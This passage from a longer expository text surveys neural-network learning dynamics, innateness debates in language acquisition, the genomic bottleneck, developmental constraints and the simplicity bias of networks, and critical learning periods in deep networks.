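The right-hand side of the equation for m, 2m(s − m), is small at the start and at the end, so learning is fastest when m is half of s.

During the early plateau, the mode grows at a nearly constant percentage rate. With s = 1 and τ = 1, it doubles about every 0.35 units of time. Doubling from 0.001 to 0.002 makes almost no difference to the loss, whereas doubling from 0.25 to 0.5 makes a large one. A plot of the logarithm of m would be a nearly straight line throughout the plateau.

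A smaller initial value m₀ makes the curve look more like a stage transition. For a mode with s = 1, the rise from 10% to 90% of the final value always takes about 2.2 units of time. Reaching 10% takes 2.4 units if m₀ is 0.001, 5.8 if it is one millionth, and 12.7 if it is one trillionth. The rise can therefore take up an arbitrarily small share of training, although the network is only leaving a saddle and no bifurcation occurs.

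The plateaus depend on the hidden layer. A linear network without one can compute the same functions, but its modes follow m(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), starting from zero. Each mode rises fastest at the beginning and reaches half its final value at 0.69τ, whatever its strength. Adding more hidden layers changes the speed of learning, but the curve stays S-shaped.

The exact solution assumes a low learning rate and a network that starts with almost no knowledge, whereas a child who meets a new problem already knows a great deal. It also doesn't cover networks with S-shaped units, such as McClelland's. But Rogers and McClelland's network, which has nonlinear units, separated broad categories before fine ones too.

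## Innate knowledge and network architecture, from the 1990s

The networks that modelled children's thinking had built-in features before training began. McClelland's had separate channels for weight and distance, and those of Shultz and colleagues could add units as they learned. Researchers have long disagreed about how much structure children begin with, especially in language.

### The poverty of the stimulus

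Nativists hold that children are born with some knowledge of grammar. Their main argument, the poverty of the stimulus, is that children hear only a small sample of the sentences their language allows, and adults seldom tell them which sentences it forbids. Yet children follow rules that the sample does not determine. For example, "he" can mean the Turtle in "The Ninja Turtle danced while he ate pizza" but not in "He danced while the Ninja Turtle ate pizza". The linguist Stephen Crain argued in 1991 that nothing children hear shows them this restriction, so they must already have the knowledge that produces it.

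In 1967 Mark Gold proved a theorem that makes part of the problem precise. It covers, for example, a set of languages whose sentences are strings of the letter a. One language allows strings of any length, and the others stop at length 1, 2, 3 and so on. A learner hears only valid strings and has to settle on the right language eventually. After hearing a, aa and aaa, it might guess that any length is allowed. If the true limit is three, no string it hears will contradict that guess. If it instead always guesses the smallest language that fits, it will never settle on the unlimited one. No strategy works for every language in this set.

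Elman, Bates and colleagues (1996), in *Rethinking Innateness*, reply that the theorem assumes an implausible kind of child, one who tests whole grammars one at a time and accepts or rejects each outright. A neural network instead adjusts graded expectations little by little. This reply limits what the theorem proves about children, but a learner still needs an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Without a preference among the languages that fit a, aa and aaa, it has no reason to expect aaaa. *Rethinking Innateness* accepts this and rejects the blank slate. Its dispute with nativists is about what form the bias takes and whether it is specific to language.

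### Representations, architecture and timing

The book distinguishes three levels at which biology can constrain what a child learns. Elman (1999), in *Origins of language*, gives the counterpart of each in a neural network:

| What is innate | In a brain | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | Particular connections between neurons | Connection weights set before training |
| Architecture | Types of neuron, layers of cortex, pathways between regions | Type of unit, learning rule, number of layers, separate input channels |
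| Timing | Schedule of cell division, and of growth and pruning of connections | Order in which data arrive, addition of units, changes in learning rate |

Innate representations constrain behavior most directly, because the connections themselves hold the knowledge. Timing acts indirectly but can have large effects. If bone formation starts late in an embryo, for example, some of the founder cells may already have gone to other tissues, and the bone ends up shorter. On this scheme, McClelland's separate channels are an architectural constraint, and the added units of Shultz and colleagues are a constraint on timing. The bias toward equal distances in their training data is not innate, because the data represent experience.

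*Rethinking Innateness* argues that innate representations are very unlikely in the human cortex. In animal experiments, researchers had moved pieces of fetal cortex from one region to another and redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex. The tissue developed properties suited to the input it received, not to the region it came from.

The book also examines a supposed gene for grammar. A 1990 report on a London family described an inherited disorder that seemed to affect only regular word endings, such as the "-ed" in "kissed". Fuller results in 1995 showed that the disorder was not specific to grammar. Affected family members did worse than their relatives on 12 of 13 language tests, scored about 20 points lower on both verbal and nonverbal IQ, and had trouble moving their mouths and tongues.

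Part of the book's case depends on defining knowledge as a specific pattern of connections. Under this definition, an architecture that made a child almost certain to acquire some rule would not count as innate knowledge of that rule. A nativist can reject this definition while still accepting the book's biological claims.

### A genome too small to list the wiring

The same argument later arose in artificial intelligence. In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus objected to descriptions of the game-playing program AlphaZero as starting from a blank slate, because its designers had built in a procedure for searching through possible moves. He argued that AI needed more innate structure. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, reached a similar view from neuroscience. Many animals do complicated things with little chance to learn them. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species,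 for example, still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

The difficulty is how a genome could carry such abilities. Each position in human DNA holds one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record:

genome: 3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits

Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. To name the target of one connection, a list must pick out one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits:

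wiring: 10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The full list would therefore need about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, which Zador rounds up to six orders of magnitude. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons, and so 302², or about 91,000, possible connections. A table with one bit for each would fill less than a thousandth of the worm's genome, and genetically similar worms do have largely the same wiring.

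Elman used a comparable calculation as evidence against innate representations. Zador used it to argue that innate abilities must pass through a "genomic bottleneck", in which the genome stores rules for wiring rather than the wiring itself. The calculation is compatible with both views, because it rules out only a genome that lists every connection separately. A short rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Choosing between the two views depends on whether compact rules can also produce a circuit that does something useful before any learning.

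### Compressing a network through the bottleneck

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this with two artificial networks. The larger network performs a task, and the smaller one, which represents the genome, generates the larger one's weights. In the simplest experiment, each neuron in the large network has a ten-digit binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

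The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and used its imperfect copy as the large network's next starting point. They repeated this cycle many times (500 for handwritten digits), then measured how well the large network performed with the weights the small network generated and no further training. Both tasks in the table have ten categories, so guessing gives 10% accuracy.

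| Task | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

At 322-fold compression, the small network used 1,973 parameters to generate 636,010 weights. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy on digits to chance, so the small network had captured more than the typical size of the weights. In the video game BeamRider, performance stayed close to that of a trained network up to about 3,500-fold compression.

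Compression gave the networks a better start but did not make them learn faster. On the photographs, they followed the same learning curve as randomly initialized networks but started farther along it. The benefit did not always carry over to other tasks. A network that began with compressed weights for digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than one that began with random weights. Early layers transferred better. With only the first layer taken from the photograph task, a network learning to read house numbers reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data with compressed weights and in 4.8 with the original weights.

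These results weaken the argument that the genome is too small to specify innate representations, because the generated weights hold knowledge before learning begins. They don't affect the evidence from transplanted cortex. The human case would also need about 170 times more compression than the best result here, though larger networks may allow more, since the labels grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. The method does not model how evolution finds such a code, because it feeds trained weights back into the "genome", which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge is Lamarckian.

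### The genome as a generative model

In Mitchell and Cheney's analogy, which is based on the autoencoder, evolution compresses the genome and the embryo decodes it. An autoencoder squeezes its input, such as a picture of a horse, through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. The few numbers in the middle layer are called latent variables. In a variational autoencoder, they describe ranges of values rather than exact ones, so sampling from them produces new pictures of horses that differ in detail. The latent variables correspond to the DNA sequences that determine what proteins do and how strongly they bind to their targets.

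The comparison helps explain how breeders can change one trait without altering the averages of all the others, even though most traits depend on many genes and most genes affect many traits. In some networks that generate faces, the latent variables are just as entangled, yet certain combinations of them change only the age of a face or only its facial hair. The comparison explains a known fact about breeding but does not predict a new one.

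On this account, a network's architecture resembles a genome only in the weak sense that it limits what can form, so calling it the network's genome is misleading. A genome holds information about a particular kind of organism, whereas a typical architecture, which engineers usually choose before training, holds little information about the task its network will perform. In the bottleneck experiments, the small network that generated the weights was the counterpart of the genome, and the large network's architecture was fixed in advance.

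### Putting a prior into the starting weights

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns each hypothesis a probability before the learner sees any data. In *One model for the learning of language*, Yang and Piantadosi (2022) built such a learner with a prior that favours short descriptions. After seeing the strings a, aa and aaa, it infers that any number of a's is allowed, because a rule with a limit of three takes longer to describe. However, its search through possible hypotheses is too slow for real languages.

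McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give a neural network a similar prior by meta-learning. In each round, they drew an artificial language at random, with simple languages more likely, and trained a copy of the network on some of its strings. They then tested the copy on other strings from the language and adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would have done better. After 25,000 rounds, they tested the network on 56 languages. It needed about as few examples as the Bayesian learner, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many.

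Meta-learning's advantage was smaller on English. In the 2023 preprint, McCoy and Griffiths trained networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts the next word better. Meta-learning lowered perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.67 with all the data, but from 57.4 to 51.2 with a much smaller network and one thirty-second of the data.

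Two replies question whether the starting weights contain a prior. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, point out that a prior is a distribution over hypotheses, whereas starting weights are a single point. Suppose a network has one parameter, and half the tasks require a value of 1 and half a value of 3. The best starting value is 2, which is close to both, but a prior would assign probability only to 1 and 3. In a large network, the starting weights can hold more than an average, because they also affect which later changes come easily.

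Well and colleagues also found that the network's performance depended on brief training. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped after 6 to 15 passes through small training sets. With 55 passes, the network did worse on new strings, most clearly in languages where few of the test strings had appeared in training. Another test used a language in which each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After 1,000 training strings with at most 16 a's, the network scored perfectly on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. It predicted the end of the string correctly for up to 38 a's but no more, so it had learned something like counting but not a rule that holds for every length.

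Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that meta-learning on a single language could help as much as meta-learning on 5,000, provided that the language required a useful mechanism such as a counter. Favouring simple languages made no difference. The benefit disappeared when they used a type of unit that cannot count. The starting weights therefore seem to contain reusable parts rather than a preference for simplicity. In Elman's terms, these parts are innate representations. McCoy and Griffiths do not claim that children's biases take this form.

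### Impossible languages

Noam Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn "impossible" languages, which humans could not acquire, as easily as real ones. If so, the models could not explain why human languages have the forms they do. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model, from scratch on English and on altered versions of it, for example with the words shuffled or reversed. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more easily. The researchers trained several models on each version, but used only one architecture and only languages derived from English.

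*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the comparison to nine languages and found that GPT-2 did not generally learn real languages better than altered ones. It did better on the real language in 28 of 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance. Shuffling words locally made eight of the nine languages harder to learn, but seven were no harder to learn when fully reversed.

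*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports the opposite for reversal. GPT-2's final loss was 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 on a version whose negation followed an odd-or-even rule, and 1.81 on a reversed version. This is weak evidence because the experiment ran each condition only once, so it cannot show how much the results vary with the seed. Reversal is a revealing test because a sentence contains the same information in either direction. An ideal predictor would do equally well on both, so any consistent difference would have to come from the learner. So far, the experiments suggest that GPT-2 has some bias toward natural local word order, but not that it separates possible languages from impossible ones.

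### What a successful network shows about children

If a network without built-in grammar learns a grammatical rule from examples, innate grammar is not logically necessary for learning that rule from those examples. This is relevant to the poverty of the stimulus argument, which is about what learning cannot do. Large language models have made the strongest versions of that argument hard to defend.

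A language model's success in learning a rule does not show that children learn it the same way. Most language models are trained on far more words than a child hears, and their architectures and learning rules have their own biases. Zador adds that training a network combines the roles of evolution and individual learning. A network that starts with random weights may therefore acquire during training what a child inherits. A network's failure is equally inconclusive, because another network might succeed with the same data.

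A closer test would give several networks different built-in biases, train them on what children hear, and compare their generalizations with children's. McCoy and Griffiths propose using their method for this. A match would show that a bias is sufficient, but not how the brain implements it. Goodale and colleagues, for example, found counters that produced much the same behavior as the prior they had set out to test.

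## Developmental constraints and the solutions training can reach

Biologists raise a counterpart to the question of inductive bias when they ask whether animal forms reflect only what natural selection favoured or also what embryos can readily produce.

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized the "adaptationist programme", the habit of explaining each trait of an organism as a product of selection for some use. They compared some traits to spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces left when a dome is set on arches. Artists may decorate these spaces, but builders did not create them for that purpose. Brigandt, in *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability*, recounts that neo-Darwinian biologists, who regarded selection as the main guide of evolution, mostly replied that constraints exist but seldom override selection.

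Biologists have not always meant the same thing by "constraint". According to Nuño de la Rosa and Müller, in *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas*, Gould and Lewontin meant a limit on the power of selection, whereas the biologist Pere Alberch meant a limit on the forms that development produces. In 1985 John Maynard Smith and colleagues, including Alberch, published a definition that many biologists adopted, in which developmental constraints are "biases on the production of variant phenotypes, or limitations on phenotypic variability" that result from the make-up and dynamics of the developmental system. This definition covers forms that development rarely produces as well as forms it cannot produce.

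### Missing toes in frogs and salamanders

Alberch studied malformed animals because selection cannot have favoured their malformations. *The Logic of Monsters* (Sánchez Arteaga, 2024) describes his experiments with Emily Gale on larvae of the frog *Xenopus laevis* and the axolotl, a salamander. They anaesthetized each larva, pricked its left hind-limb bud at four points and covered the bud for 25 minutes with filter paper soaked in colchicine, a drug that stops cells from dividing. As controls, they used the untreated right limb and repeated the procedure with a colchicine-free solution. More than 90% of the animals survived.

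In both species, about a third of the treated limbs lost a whole toe. The frogs lost the first toe much more often than any other, while the axolotls lost only the fifth. Wild frog and salamander species that have reduced or lost toes differ in the same way. Alberch and Gale explained this by the order in which toes form, which differs between the two groups. When a limb bud has too few cells, the toes that normally form last do not appear.

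The experiment shows that development can determine which toe disappears, whatever causes the shortage of cells. It does not rule out a role for selection in the evolution of the wild species. Selection for a smaller body, for example, could shrink the limb bud, and the order of toe formation would then determine which toe was lost. Selection may also have shaped that order.

Frietson Galis and colleagues object that evolution removes digits by destroying rudiments that have already formed. They argue that the five-digit pattern persists because the genes involved have other important effects. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller reply that this addresses why digits are hard to lose, whereas Alberch and Gale asked why frogs and salamanders lose different digits.

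In *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, Salazar-Ciudad (2021) accepts that development matters but rejects the words "constraint" and "bias". A bias is a departure from an expected distribution. Here that would be one in which form varies equally in every direction, and nobody has proposed how an embryo could produce it. Without development there would be no bodily form to vary. Salazar-Ciudad therefore wants biologists to ask which variations each kind of development makes possible, rather than why some imaginable animals are missing.

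This objection is weaker for neural networks because researchers can define a learner that treats all functions alike, calculate how it would perform, and compare a real network with it.

### How common forms can beat fitter ones

Alberch pictured development as a map on which each point is a combination of developmental parameters, such as the rate of cell division, and each region is a phenotype. A phenotype with a larger region is more stable because a small change in the parameters is less likely to cross the region's boundary.

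Biologists can measure the sizes of such regions when they know the genotype–phenotype map, meaning which phenotype each genotype produces. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) defines a genotype's robustness as the fraction of its one-mutation neighbours that share its phenotype.

RNA is a convenient case, because a computer can predict how a short RNA sequence will fold. In *The arrival of the frequent* (2014), Schaper and Louis treated the sequence as the genotype and the folded shape as the phenotype. There are about 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 letters, but they fold into only 11,219 shapes. The frequency of a shape p is

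F(p) = number of sequences that fold into p ÷ number of all sequences

A few shapes account for most of the sequences. The time an evolving population takes to discover a new shape is roughly inversely proportional to the chance that a mutation produces it. In simulations, populations found the most frequent shapes within about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, they had missed more than 42% of the shapes that were a single mutation away from sequences with the starting shape.

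Schaper and Louis then simulated 1,000 individuals with 12-letter sequences and gave two new shapes higher fitness than the current one. A mutation led to the first with a probability of 0.067 and to the second with 0.0015, about 45 times lower. The first shape was much more likely to take over the population, even when the second was much fitter. Once the first shape had taken over, no single mutation could change it into the second. RNA folding is far simpler than the growth of a limb, so these simulations show how strong the effect can be but not how often it has determined the forms of animals.

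### From parameters to functions

Ard Louis, the second author of the RNA study, later helped apply the same approach to neural networks in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). The paper's parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's parameters, θ, to the function f that the network computes. The counterpart of F(p) is P(f), the probability that randomly drawn parameters produce f.

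The simplest case is a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each by a weight and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero. If the weights come independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the possible results are:

| Weights | Output for inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 |
| Both positive | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1/4 |
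| First positive, second negative and larger in size | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1/8 |
| First positive and larger in size, second negative | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/8 |
| First negative and larger in size, second positive | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1/8 |
| First negative, second positive and larger in size | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1/8 |

Of the 16 possible functions of two such inputs, ten never appear, and two of the remaining six are twice as likely as the other four. The perceptron therefore has both kinds of constraint in Maynard Smith's definition.

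Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* that, for perceptrons of this type with n inputs, the number of input combinations that produce a 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128, and the seven functions that output 1 for exactly one combination share another 1/128.

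For larger networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues use an upper limit from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) − b)

K(f) is the complexity of f. The constants a and b differ between networks but are the same for every function. If a is 1, each extra unit of complexity halves the limit, and 20 extra units lower it by a factor of about a million. Ideally, K(f) would be the Kolmogorov complexity of f, which is the length of the shortest program that produces f. No general method can compute this, so researchers instead measure how well the list of the function's outputs compresses.

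Mathematicians have proved the limit only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large. The limit also does not show that a given network has a bias, only that any strong bias should favour simple functions. The perceptron theorem proves such a bias for one very small kind of network. The limit also works for RNA folding and for a formula that prices financial options, so the mathematics that networks share with RNA is not specifically biological.

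### Sampling random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the prediction on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If all were equally likely, no realistic sample would contain the same function twice.

The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the parameters and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions came up again and again, and all the frequent ones were simple. The probabilities closely followed the rule

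P(function of rank r) = 1 ÷ (r × ln 2¹²⁸)

The rule gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and implies that the probabilities of all the functions span 39 powers of ten. Most of that range is extrapolated, since ten billion samples are too few to measure probabilities far below one in ten billion. The frequent functions stayed much the same when the researchers drew the parameters from different distributions.

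These random networks are the closest counterpart to Alberch's treated limbs, because they show which forms arise before anything selects among them. They don't show that the bias helps a trained network generalize (perform well on new data).

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of networks' preference for simple functions by varying its strength. The preference weakens as the random starting weights become more spread out. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested it on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker preference made many more errors. When it was very complex, both kinds did badly. A learner that chose at random among all functions fitting the training data did no better than chance.

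The researchers estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. It fell short because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^(−K/2), functions of complexity 20 are together 32 times as likely as functions of complexity 10, although each one is 1/32 as likely. The network will then usually fit the data with a function that is too complicated.

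Mingard and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained networks on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. More widely spread starting weights also change the path that gradient descent takes, so the errors alone do not prove that the map was responsible. The seven-input networks provide stronger evidence. For these, the researchers used only random sampling and the data to estimate how complex the trained networks' functions would be, and the estimates matched the main trends.

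### The map or the optimizer

An optimizer, such as stochastic gradient descent, is the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters. Many researchers think the optimizer steers networks toward solutions that generalize. If the parameter-function map is responsible instead, other ways of finding parameters that fit the data should produce networks that generalize about as well.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, directly compared training with random sampling. For each task they trained between 10,000 and a million networks until each made no errors on the training data. They identified each network's function by its answers on a test set and counted how often training produced that function. They then estimated how often random sampling would produce the same function among networks that fit the training data. The two probabilities agreed closely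 across several architectures, image and film-review data, and several variants of gradient descent, although the choice of optimizer made small but measurable differences. The sampling estimates relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

According to a related proposal, the volume hypothesis, solutions that generalize well occupy much more of the parameter space than those that generalize badly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that a low-loss region twice as wide along each of N parameters has 2^N times the volume, or about 10³⁰ times for 100 parameters. Experimenters have also used incorrect labels to train networks into bad solutions and found that these had significantly smaller volumes.

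The most direct test is guess and check, which repeatedly draws random parameters and keeps only those that give no errors on the training data. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks found this way generalize well. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) proved that the method is guaranteed to generalize given enough training examples, a number that depends on −log p, where p is the chance that a random network computes the target function. Reducing p from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles −log p.

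Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found the opposite of Chiang and colleagues. Their randomly sampled networks generalized worse than networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, and they attributed the earlier result to that study's starting weights and loss scaling. But they used at most 32 training examples, because guess and check quickly becomes too slow as examples are added. A random guess at 32 yes-or-no labels gets all 32 right about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

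Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated volumes with a method from physics instead of blind guessing, and used larger training sets. In many of their models, most of the volume with a low training loss generalized at least as well as carefully tuned gradient descent. In one example, the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied image classifiers with weights of +1 or −1, using 30, 300 or 600 training images. Their program moved through the possible weights while avoiding combinations of training and test accuracy it had already visited often. This let them estimate how many weight settings produced each combination, including very rare ones. Across three architectures and two image datasets, gradient descent's advantage over random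 sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

This reconciles the two sets of results reasonably well, although 600 images is still a small training set and most networks do not have such restricted weights. The network's width and depth also matter. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) analyses linear networks similar to those of Saxe and colleagues. It proves that guess and check improves as these networks become deeper but gets worse as they become wider, which makes gradient descent necessary for wide networks.

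Even where the volume hypothesis holds, it does not explain why good solutions occupy so much of parameter space. *Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) reproduced the result of Chiang and colleagues with a different loss, but could not reproduce it with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. The volumes therefore seem to follow from the parameter-function map.

The evidence suggests that the map is the main reason networks of this kind generalize at all, and that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce or networks are very wide. These experiments used small networks on fairly simple tasks, and they do not rule out that the early part of a run influences which solution it reaches.

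### Selection without a population

In evolution, mutation supplies variants and selection filters them, so a developmental constraint limits which variants selection can act on. Guess and check similarly varies the parameters blindly and then discards the networks that fail.

Unlike evolution, ordinary training does not select from a supply of random variants. The gradient directs its changes, so it could move toward a rare function that random variation would almost never find. The mathematics of genotype–phenotype maps therefore predicts the result of training only to the extent that gradient descent reaches functions about as often as random sampling does. Mingard and colleagues found that it roughly does, but Peleg and Hein's results show that it does not when there is very little data.

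The frequent RNA shape won because it took over the population before the fitter one appeared. In a training run, a common function is more likely to result than a rare one, but it does not displace it. Training is more like evolution when engineers train many networks and keep the best, because they are then choosing among variants. If the map and the optimizer rarely produce some function, it is unlikely to be among the candidates, however well it would have performed.

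## Critical periods in trained networks, from 2017

A critical period is a window in which a deficit in input does damage that later normal input does not repair. The best-known example comes from experiments on kittens that Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel published from 1963. When they covered one eye early in a kitten's life, the animal permanently lost vision in that eye. Covering both eyes for the same period did less damage, which suggests that the eyes compete. In humans, an early cataract or squint can cause amblyopia, a loss of acuity in one eye that affects about one adult in fifty and may persist after surgery.

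*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) summarizes the most widely accepted explanation for critical periods in the brain, which is that biochemical processes reduce plasticity with age, so new connections form less easily. Other proposed explanations include the pruning of disused connections and the insulation of nerve fibres. Artificial networks have none of these mechanisms, so a critical period in a network would have to come from something else.

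### Blurred images

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained networks to sort small colour photographs into ten classes. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each image from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a set number of epochs (passes through the training data), they switched to clear images and trained for 160 more epochs, so every network saw the same number of clear images.

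If the blur lasted beyond about 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained without blur. In tests that varied the starting time, a 40-epoch blur did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, during the period of fastest learning, and had little or no effect when it began late. Kittens with one eye covered for 10 to 12 days at different ages show a similar curve. Only the shapes of the curves are similar, since the network had a single input and was tested on naming objects, not on seeing fine stripes.

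Other early deficits did less harm than blur. Networks recovered almost completely from upside-down images or scrambled class labels. An upside-down photograph still contains fine edges and textures, so the network can keep much of what it learned. Replacing the images with random noise did lasting damage, but less. Noise contains no information about photographs, whereas blurred photographs train the network to ignore fine detail. After a long period of blur, the network's first layer responded only to smooth patterns, and it did not later learn to detect fine ones.

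### Fisher information

Achille and colleagues looked for a change inside the network that would explain the window. They used Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the parameters affects the network's predictions. For one parameter w, it is

F = average of (d log p(y|x) ÷ dw)²

where p(y|x) is the probability that the network assigns to answer y for image x. The average is over the images and over answers drawn from the network's own predictions.

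If a network gives the answer "cat" a probability of p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−w)), the Fisher information F for w is p(1 − p). At w = 0, p is 0.5, F is 0.25, and increasing w by 0.1 raises p by 0.025. At w = 4, p is 0.982, F is 0.018, and the same increase raises p by less than 0.002.

The total Fisher information over all parameters rose quickly in early training and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving slowly. The network's sensitivity to blur rose and fell at about the same times. Achille and colleagues conclude that a network first builds strong connections and then loses the ability to reorganize them. But this evidence is correlational, and the example above shows that Fisher information can fall simply because a network has become confident.

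When networks were trained on clear images, the middle layers held most of the Fisher information, but training on blurred images shifted it to the higher layers. This shift could partly reverse if the blur ended early in training, but not if it ended late.

### The effect of the learning rate

In the main blur experiment, the learning rate fell by 3% every epoch, so a network that switched from blurred to clear images at epoch 100 began training on the clear ones at about a twentieth of the original rate. Achille and colleagues also found a critical period, though a longer one, with a constant learning rate of 0.001, a fiftieth of the main experiment's starting rate. A falling rate therefore cannot be the only cause of the critical period, though a low rate still could be.

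Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the damage from blur in another architecture. Resetting the learning rate to its initial value when the blur ended nearly closed the gap in accuracy. Training on clear images can therefore repair most of the damage if the learning rate is high enough.

A falling learning rate is a kind of maturational timetable, because engineers impose it and it reduces plasticity regardless of the data the network has trained on. Experiments that use one are therefore weak evidence against a biological timetable for critical periods, and experiments with a constant rate are more useful.

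### Competition between pathways

In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), Kleinman, Achille and Soatto built a network with two inputs, one for the left half of each image and one for the right. They blurred only the right half at first. After a long enough period of blur, the units in the final layer responded almost entirely to the left half, even after 180 more epochs with both halves clear. Accuracy fell much less than the response to the right half, because the left half often contains enough information to name the object.

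In another experiment, both halves were sharp but came from different images, to roughly imitate a squint. Most units ended up responding to one half or the other, much as neurons do in monkeys with squints. Another network was trained to recognize actions from two frames of a video. Mismatched frames early in training lowered its final accuracy by up to 20%. The same disturbance did little harm when the network first learned to fill in hidden parts of the frames, a task that rewards using one frame to reconstruct the other.

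The 2023 study reproduced the competition in linear networks like those of Saxe and colleagues, where each strong pattern in the data is a mode with strength s. Two separate pathways, A and B, share the work of learning each mode. If each pathway has D layers of equal initial strength, A's contribution follows

τ dKₐ/dt = D Kₐ^(2 − 2/D) (s − Kₐ − K_b)

and B's follows the same equation with the labels exchanged. Learning stops when the two contributions add up to s.

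As an example, let s = 1 and let both contributions start at 0.001. B is blocked until A reaches 0.1, after which both learn freely:

| Layers in each pathway | Final contribution of A | Final contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.0014 |

With one layer, both contributions grow at the same speed, so B ends only slightly behind. With two layers, each contribution grows in proportion to its current size, so A keeps its hundredfold lead. With three layers, the lead widens to almost 700-fold. A block that comes after both pathways have finished learning has no effect because no error remains to correct, so the critical period ends without any change in the learning rule.

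This model also reproduces the result of a 1972 experiment by the anatomist R. W. Guillery, who covered one eye of an animal and damaged a small area of the other eye's retina. The covered eye later took over only the part of the visual field that the damaged area would have served. In the model, the blocked pathway learned only the mode that the researchers had removed from the other pathway.

However, the two-pathway network always ends up computing the same function, even though the early block changes how much each pathway contributes to it. When the two inputs of a linear network share a layer, as in an example from the 2022 study, even the internal effects of an early block eventually disappear.

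Kleinman and colleagues studied a loss of skill by training linear networks to fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 table built from five underlying patterns. Networks that had first trained for long enough on a table with ten patterns made larger errors, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks. It appeared when 2,000 of the 10,000 entries were visible, but not when 3,000 or 4,000 were. With few visible entries, the network could fit them while keeping the extra patterns it had learned. One-layer networks showed no effect, but they could not fill in missing entries anyway.

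### Learning a second language

People who start a second language early usually learn it better than those who start late. Young children who lose contact with their first language can forget it entirely, which seldom happens to adults who emigrate. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether learning alone produces these patterns.

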